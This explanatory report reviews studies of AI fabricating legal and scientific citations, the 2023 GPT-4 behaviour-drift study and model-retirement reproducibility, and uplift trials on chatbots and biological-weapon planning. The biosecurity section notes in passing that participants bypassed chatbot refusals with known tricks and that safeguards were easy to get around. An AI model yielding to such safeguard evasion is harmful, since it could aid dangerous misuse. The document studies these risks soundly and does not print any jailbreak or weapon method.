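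Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One excerpt, from "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", began as a claim over a death and turned into a claim over an overbooked flight. It had the docket number of an unrelated case and cited other decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it, but testified that he never thought ChatGPT could have made it up.

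Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making false or misleading statements to the court. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. He ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

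### Error rates on legal questions

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, measured how often models gave false answers about American case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and sent more than 800,000 queries to four models, none of which had a search tool. Some questions were simple, such as which court decided a case. Others asked for a quotation from the opinion or the year a later court overruled it.

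On the questions with a recorded answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2, a smaller model from Meta, was wrong 88% of the time. Five harder kinds of question, such as what a case had decided, had no answer key, so the team put each question to the model twice at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-4 to detect contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so this method gives a minimum error rate, but it misses any mistake that the model repeats.

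The 58% is the share of GPT-4's answers that were wrong in the main test, where all the cases were real. A wrong answer about whether a court had affirmed or reversed an earlier ruling counted as a hallucination, so the figure is not the rate at which GPT-4 invented cases. The random sample also included many obscure cases. Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and dropped sharply for its most prominent decisions. They were highest for the district courts, where most federal cases begin, so people with ordinary disputes could expect worse answers than the models gave about famous cases.

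### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers said that they had largely solved the problem by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system first searches a database for relevant documents, then gives them to the model along with the question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the publishers' products on 202 preregistered legal questions that they had written or collected. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

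They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

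The tools compare differently in the last column, which is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate mainly because it so often gave no complete answer. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three other tools.

Many of the errors were subtler than those in Mata's case. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated the opposite of what a court had decided. When the researchers asked about a fictional judge's notable opinions, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by someone else. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

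Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, complained that the first version of the study had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted a company claim about AI-Assisted Research, a product they had not tested. These criticisms were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the team access to that product three times, according to the 2024 preprint by Magesh and colleagues. The company granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research then hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

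Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. The choice of questions matters, and the study did not use a random sample of lawyers' searches. But the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, one of the more artificial types, and their hallucination rates remained high on general legal research. Unusual questions therefore probably explain only part of the gap between the company's results and the study's. The company's post included no questions or grades that outsiders could check.

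In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis said that it had guaranteed real linked citations, not perfect answers, and that it had since released an improved version. It also advertised the study as proof that its product beat Thomson Reuters'.

### Why the rates differ so much

Early studies of ChatGPT reported that 15% to 94% of its references were invented. The figures below come from *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research*, *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, and the review of earlier studies in Walters and Wilder's paper.

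| Subject | References checked | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | 86 | 15% |
| Kidney disease | 610 | 31% |
| Ten medical specialties | 115 | 47% |
| Radiology | 343 | 64% |
| Migraine drugs | 115 | 66% |
| Geography | 18 | 94% |

ChatGPT is more likely to invent references when asked for evidence that does not exist. The migraine researchers also asked about drugs that have no role in preventing migraine, and ChatGPT supplied studies supporting them, so the comparison does not show that it knew stem cells four times as well as migraine. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. Within a single study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that 66% of the references in papers on healthcare disparities were invented, compared with 34% in papers on recent advances.

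The model version also matters, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same week shows. Access to a search tool matters too, because it can supply real references for the model to copy.

Definitions can change a rate even when the answers are the same. Walters and Wilder found that 18% of GPT-4's references were invented. If each reference had an independent 18% chance of being invented, a paper with ten references would contain at least one with probability

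1 − (1 − 0.18)^10 ≈ 86%.

The rate of invention would be 18% if a study counted references and 86% if it counted papers. The 18% is not comparable to the 58% that Dahl and colleagues found for GPT-4, because they counted wrong answers about real cases. It is also not comparable to the 17% for Lexis+ AI, which is a share of whole answers.

### Newer models

Later models still invent references, though fewer of them. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 references that ChatGPT gave in response to questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 (7.1%) were invented. Fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail, and only 8% of the queries produced a fully correct list. An earlier study that the paper cites found 7.9% invented references with GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and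 the prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions also differed.

Errors in real references have persisted too. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o on psychiatric topics and found that 36% of the 141 real references GPT-4o gave had a wrong DOI, the code that identifies an article online.

GPT-5 dates from 2025 and stronger models have since replaced it, so 7% should not be taken as the rate for the best systems of late 2026. The figure is also for the default product, so it does not show how much web search would lower the rate. To measure that, researchers would have to ask one model the same questions with search on and off. The comparison between GPT-4 and the legal tools suggests that search helps, but those products also differed in other ways.

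Search does not remove the risk entirely. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. According to the extract from its report in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

### Lower rates and more cases

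Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods. It held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Nadia Hicks writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

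A seventeenfold increase in 17 months does not mean that models became worse. The number of recorded cases depends on four things multiplied together:

cases = filings written with AI × share containing a falsehood × share that nobody corrects × share that a court notices and writes about.

AI use has grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the share of references that a model invented fell from 18% to 7% while people generated ten times as many references, the number of invented ones would still rise about fourfold. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know what to look for, which raises the number of invented references found even if the filings don't change.

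Charlotin's database also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and omits the larger number of fake citations that no court has written about. The total shows that the problem is widespread, but it cannot be used to estimate the risk for any one filing.

Nature (2026) reported that analyses over the previous year had begun to find invented references in published scientific papers also. The researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a citation with a title similar to that of his 2021 preprint. It listed *Nature* as the journal, although he had never formally published the work. According to Longreads (2026), Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI studies the problem, calls such mixtures of real parts "Frankenstein" citations. They are harder to catch than complete inventions because a quick search turns up something similar.

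Courts have responded with penalties and new rules. In 2026 a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Software can check in seconds whether a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

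## Whether GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023

Comparing GPT-4's error rates with GPT-3.5's is harder if either model changes while keeping the same name. By the summer of 2023, many regular users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its launch in March. Some suspected OpenAI of lowering the model's quality to save money, which the company denied. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had recognised 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, which seemed to prove the users right.

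### The March and June snapshots

The Stanford and Berkeley team used the API to test the March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They sent the same prompts to all four at a low temperature of 0.1 and published the responses. The first version of the paper covered four tasks. Both models improved by about two percentage points on 467 visual puzzles, and results changed more on the other three tasks.

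| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a prime number (500 questions) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Wrote code that ran as returned (50 problems) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Answered a sensitive question directly (100 questions) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and other reports declared that it was. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told the magazine that it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether either model was improving. The table supports his caution. GPT-3.5 got much better on the prime numbers while GPT-4 got much worse, and GPT-4 refused more of the sensitive questions, which was probably what OpenAI wanted.

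### Five hundred questions with the same answer

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer every time, without doing any mathematics.

Suppose that a share *p* of the numbers in a test are prime. If a model calls a share *a* of the primes prime and a share *b* of the composites composite, then

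score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

| Model's habit | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 50% |

A model that switches from one habit to the other seems to lose all its ability on the first test but shows no change on the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so its last digit did not reveal that it was composite. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only their default answers had changed.

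GPT-4's longer replies from March did not show that it had done any calculation. When asked whether 19,997 was prime, it listed the primes up to 139 as possible divisors and said that none divided it, without showing any division.

The programming result had a similar problem. The prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshots added formatting marks before and after it. These marks make code easier to read on a web page but stop it from running. The team had not checked whether the code between the marks was correct.

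### What survived the revision

Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers, chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that the results on the primes stayed the same. This assumption fits the paper's breakdown of GPT-4's answers in June.

| | Primes | Primes and composites together | Composites |
|---|---|---|---|
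| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% | 66% |

The June version of GPT-4 labeled nearly every number composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found, and scored about as well as guessing. The March version did better than they had suggested, but many of the new composites were easy to identify. About 67% of the composites in the tested range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that labeled those numbers composite and all others prime would score 84% on the test, which had equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4 scored the same in March.

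The match does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but other evidence also suggests that it did. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 because the number is even, but wrongly accepted 4,323 as prime, although it is divisible by 3. It nearly always wrongly called Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, and these could not be ruled out by their last digit. The two teams' results therefore differ mainly because the teams chose different composites.

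GPT-4 had still changed in one important way. When the prompt told it to think step by step, its replies averaged 638 characters in March but only four in June, just enough for an answer such as "[No]".

A new task in the revised paper made the effect of this change clearer. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The team asked how many happy numbers were in each of 500 short ranges, so a model could not score well by always answering "yes" or always answering "no".

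| GPT-4's score | Asked only for the answer | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The March and June versions of GPT-4 did about equally well when asked only for the answer. When asked to work through the steps, the March version gained 57 points, while the June version usually skipped the steps and gained only three. This difference is much better evidence of a real change than the original prime-number test.

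The programming result, however, reversed when the team removed the extra text. Without it, GPT-4's code passed the tests on 52% of problems in March and 70% in June. With only 50 problems, the improvement could be due to chance, but there was no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

### A change in behaviour or a loss of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They explained that a model gets its capabilities mainly from initial training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat for an update. Companies then fine-tune the model regularly, which can change its behaviour a great deal. An update could therefore change how a model responds to an old prompt even if the model could still do the task.

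This is a good reason to expect capabilities to last, but it doesn't measure them. Fine-tuning can also suppress a capability, and researchers can show that a model has kept it only by finding a prompt or a fairer way of scoring that brings it out again. Removing the formatting marks did this for programming. For happy numbers, the team tried only the two prompts in the table, and neither restored GPT-4's March score. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that "slightly different prompts" were needed to bring out the capability. That is plausible, but the published results for happy numbers do not test it.

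Other results in the revised paper make a general loss of ability unlikely. GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%. Its response rate on 1,506 opinion poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, but this was a change of policy rather than a loss of knowledge. In the paper's example, GPT-4 declined to answer because it had no personal opinions.

Strict scoring could also make GPT-4 seem to have improved. In one test, a program used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions that required several facts. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. But the program could read GPT-4's replies only in a particular format, which the March version often failed to use. In the paper's example, the March version found the right answer, but the program returned an error message.

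Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this was a main reason for the changes. Several of their results support this, including those on happy numbers and unwanted formatting marks. Their most extreme figure is less convincing. GPT-4's compliance with one instruction about how to present an answer fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, but the June version put its answers in square brackets as requested and failed because it capitalised the first letter.

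GPT-4 changed between March and June, and for some prompts the change was large. The study does not show that it became less capable overall, or that OpenAI deliberately made it worse. Matei Zaharia, a co-author, confirmed that he and his colleagues were not suggesting this. Whether GPT-4 still had the capability made little practical difference to someone whose software had stopped working. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that developers come to trust a certain behaviour, which then "changes without you knowing".

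### One eye exam, three scores

Most researchers in early 2023 were not looking for drift, but some found signs of it when they repeated a test. A University of Toronto team gave ChatGPT 125 practice questions for the American ophthalmology board exam. HCPLive's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Appears to Improve on Ophthalmic Knowledge Assessment* reports that ChatGPT answered 46% correctly in January, 58% in February and 84% in March.

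The March test used GPT-4, so the last increase is a difference between two models, and it was far too large to be due to chance. The increase from January to February is harder to interpret because both tests used ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated it in the meantime, but the replies would have varied even without an update, and the team asked each question only once per test.

In the earlier test on radiation and cancer biology, up to a third of GPT-3.5's answers changed from one run to the next. If a third of the 125 eye questions, about 42, switched at random between right and wrong, some switches would cancel out, and the typical difference between two runs would be about √42, or 6.5 questions. ChatGPT's score rose by 15 questions, and a change that large would happen by chance only about one time in fifty.

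An update is therefore the more likely explanation, but on these assumptions the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 percentage points. The team could have measured the random variation by running the questions five times in each month. Without those repeated runs, readers have to rely on an estimate from another exam.

A second group tested two versions of ChatGPT on larger sets of ophthalmology questions. In *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in Ophthalmology* (2023), the 9 January version scored 42.7% on 260 questions from the same question bank. ChatGPT Plus, the subscription version, scored 49.2%, with a spread of about one point. On 260 questions from another source, the two versions scored 55.8% and 59.4%, respectively. These results also suggest an improvement, though a smaller one than the Toronto team found.

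In their opinion-poll test, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to measure random variation. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers differed, so random variation could explain only a small part of the change.

On the medical licensing questions, as in the radiation test, many answers changed even though the total score stayed nearly constant. GPT-3.5's score fell by less than one point between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers were different.

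Some researchers exaggerated what repetition could explain. In *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability*, Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024) contrast two studies of American Heart Association life support exams. ChatGPT failed the basic exam when one team asked each question once, and passed when another team asked each question three times. But repeating a question does not by itself raise a model's average score. The second study, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, also used open-ended questions and reported that ChatGPT did better on them than on multiple choice, so the format may explain much of the improvement.

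Zhu and colleagues' advice to plan repetitions from the start is still sound. They warn that a journal's reviewers may ask for repetitions months later. By then the company may have updated the model, so the new answers would not be repetitions of the same test.

### When companies withdraw a model

Using a fixed snapshot avoids this problem only while the snapshot is available. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a model that wrote computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that the switch was supposed to give better results. But a better model doesn't help researchers check an old study,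 because a different result could mean either that the original study was wrong or that the two models differ.

After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex for a limited time. The company then promised to keep GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots for only three months, and AI Snake Oil called the prospects for reproducible research on them "dim-to-nonexistent". This was too pessimistic about the timing, because the March snapshot of GPT-4 lasted three years. OpenAI's policy is now to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. However, it announced on 14 October 2026 that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later.

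All four snapshots in the drift study have now been withdrawn. Anyone can still regrade the responses that Chen and colleagues published, but researchers can no longer collect new ones in the normal way. An inexpensive experiment could once have shown whether the June version of GPT-4 would count happy numbers correctly with a better prompt, but that question will probably now stay open.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many medical studies face the same problem, using abstracts published between 2022 and March 2026. The team used GPT-4o to extract the names of the models tested, then looked up when companies had withdrawn or planned to withdraw the 50 most common. The final set contained 5,242 papers and 8,931 mentions of a model, since some papers tested more than one.

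In 41.6% of the mentions, the company had already withdrawn the model when the paper came out or was due to withdraw it within two years. Only 2.9% involved a model that was already unavailable. In most of the other cases, another team could still have repeated the study if it had acted quickly. For some models, other teams had little or no time to do so. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that tested it appeared after its withdrawal.

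The two-year limit also means that 41.6% is not an estimate for the first wave of studies. Wolfrath and colleagues assigned both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, which is more than two years after any paper published in 2023, so those papers counted as lower risk even though their models are no longer available either. The model used in many GPT-3.5 studies became unavailable in September 2024, two years earlier than the analysis assumes.

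The figure is also limited because the team read only abstracts and so missed any exact version given in the full text. They also left out papers whose abstracts named only a family such as "ChatGPT", because they could not match these to one model. Extraction errors are probably a smaller problem, since reviewers who checked 50 extractions found them about 96% accurate.

Company plans have also changed since the analysis. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o, which accounted for 1,318 mentions, as having no shutdown date. Under OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, every GPT-4o paper published after mid-January 2025 falls within the two-year limit. If all the GPT-4o papers fell within it, the total would rise from 42% to 56%.

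Only 12% of the mentions were of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using such models when a result must stay reproducible for a long time, and storing a copy with the paper. Their own analysis used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down in January.

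## Early tests of whether chatbots help make biological weapons

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely cited classroom exercise, run by a team at MIT, in which people without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The team concluded that chatbots would make pandemic pathogens "widely accessible" as soon as scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The claim later appeared in a US Senate press release, although the exercise had not compared the chatbots with anything. The researchers also kept no detailed records, so the exercise would have been hard to repeat even while the models were available.

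### One hour in a classroom

The exercise was part of a course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and no one with graduate-level training in the sciences took part. Each group had one hour and one computer, with access to GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. The paper is based on what the groups then reported they had learned.

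According to the reports, the chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them and pointed to published protocols. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals. None of the groups did laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and they described their study as a "qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous experiment.

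The exercise is good evidence that the chatbots' safeguards were easy to get around. But it could not establish the claim about access, because it involved about ten people asking questions for an hour, and claims about what users can achieve are the hardest of the five kinds to support.

Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported the exercise the same month and described the participants as undergraduates, though the paper does not. In July, two US senators introduced bills on AI and biological risk. The announcement from the Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), mentioned only "increasing warnings".

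When the senators reintroduced one of the bills in February 2025, the press release *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025) made the more specific claim that an MIT study had found that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses". The paper's summary had said only that AI "threatens to allow" untrained people to identify, acquire and release viruses, and no participant had developed anything. Two controlled studies had been public for a year by then, but the press release mentioned neither.

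### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

Researchers call the improvement that a model gives its users "uplift". To measure it, they have to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet. The MIT exercise had no internet-only group. Its participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they learned may not have come from the chatbots.

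In the same month, Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) called it an open question whether chatbots taught such material better than search engines. Chatbots might, because they can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and mention things the user did not know to ask about.

Even a large improvement in finding information may matter little if something else is the main obstacle. As a simplified model,

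chance of success = chance of finding the information × chance of carrying out the work once informed.

Suppose 90% of people who tried could already find the information online. A perfect chatbot that helped only with information would raise their overall chance of success by at most a ninth. If only 10% could find it, the same chatbot could raise the chance tenfold.

Critics objected that policy arguments relied on evidence without a control group. *Propaganda or Science* checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source models. Some led to statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see. It concluded that the rest depended on a single "experiment" that also lacked one.

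Soice and colleagues said they published anyway because they considered the results worrying enough to share so that others could fix the vulnerability. Waiting for a proper trial would have delayed the warning by months and made it less useful.

This argument is more convincing for some precautions than for others. The team wanted outside experts to test models before release, which could provide the missing evidence. They also wanted companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, and noted that the importance of screening had been well known since 2006, long before ChatGPT. Their third proposal, removing certain research papers from training data, would make models less useful to legitimate researchers in those fields, so the case for it depends much more on how large the uplift is.

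### Two controlled studies in January 2024

The first controlled study was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from RAND, an American research organisation. Teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot, giving 12 teams in the main comparison. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, and RAND combined the scores into one measure of viability. The report does not name the two models, which dated from summer 2023.

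On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Among those with GPT-4, the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and the others had the standard model. Everyone completed five written tasks in a session of up to five hours, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

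| Study | Group | Measure | Change with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 12 teams | Viability (1–9) | −0.22 |
| OpenAI | 50 experts | Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 |
| | | Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 |
| | 50 students | Accuracy (1–10) | +0.25 |
| | | Completeness (1–10) | +0.41 |

Neither organisation found a statistically significant difference. RAND's experts did not consider any of the plans satisfactory, whether written with or without a chatbot. One of the two chatbots refused to answer so many questions that its users went back to searching the web.

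Three additional RAND teams showed how much a plan's quality depended on who wrote it. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans, despite having a chatbot. The third team, which was skilled at getting around safeguards, produced the best plan, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. That plan was also scored without the formal discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

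Both organisations doubted that information was the main obstacle. OpenAI's team found dangerous material online more easily than they had expected, yet biological attacks are rare. RAND counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which is about 0.02%, not the 0.0001% printed in the report. The rarity is consistent with laboratory work being the main obstacle, but it could also mean that few terrorists have wanted to use biological weapons.

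### Why "no significant difference" did not mean "no risk"

RAND's difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the chatbots could have made the plans noticeably worse or better.

The study was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the true effect was at least about 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet-only teams' average score.

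OpenAI's result depended heavily on how many comparisons it made. Researchers who run many tests will find some "significant" differences by chance, so they normally require stronger evidence from each test. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and the usual correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI reported that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

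With about 25 people in each group, a single test at the ordinary threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods are mainly designed to limit false alarms, while in a safety test, missing a real danger may be much worse.

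The two studies are still evidence against chatbots having a very large effect, though they don't rule out a modest one. If chatbots in 2023 had turned untrained people into capable planners, RAND's two inexperienced teams should have done better than they did.

RAND's public summary went further than the report itself, which warned that future models might be more capable. Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study had examined only planning, so RAND may have overstated its results by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. The result led to at least one correction. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on an online forum wanted to publicise it partly because they had passed on the earlier claims in a newsletter.

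### Expert-level answers and written plans

Later models answer questions about laboratory biology far better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in specialised laboratory work, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. The test does not measure what a beginner could do with the model's answers.

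*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with eight sets of computer-based and written biology tasks. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

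Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, much as in the Oxford trial of medical advice.

Amazon obtained a different result when it asked people to write whole attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 527 non-experts, about 140 of them assigned to biology. Some planned with only the internet, some had an unreleased, unnamed model from the start, and some planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model found no "material uplift" in biology. Radiological weapons were the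 only one of the four kinds of weapon in the study to meet that standard.

That standard was demanding because the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. This rule guards against false alarms but, as OpenAI had warned, makes it easier to miss a real effect.

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of the model that had no safeguards. Gupta and colleagues list the result as a 2.53-fold improvement. The trial was too small to measure precisely how much the model helped, but Anthropic did not need a precise figure to decide on a precaution. It released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model provided a dangerous level of help, according to a summary of Anthropic's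 *System card* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, credited no other company with such a trial.

### Novices in the laboratory

A written plan does not show that someone can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience on five practical tasks that modelled stages of work with viruses. Participants spent up to eight weeks on the tasks and were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from August 2025, GPT-5. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

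Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The team had expected about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Participants with models did better on other measures. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in one analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models therefore probably helped a little, but participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn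 by watching someone do them.

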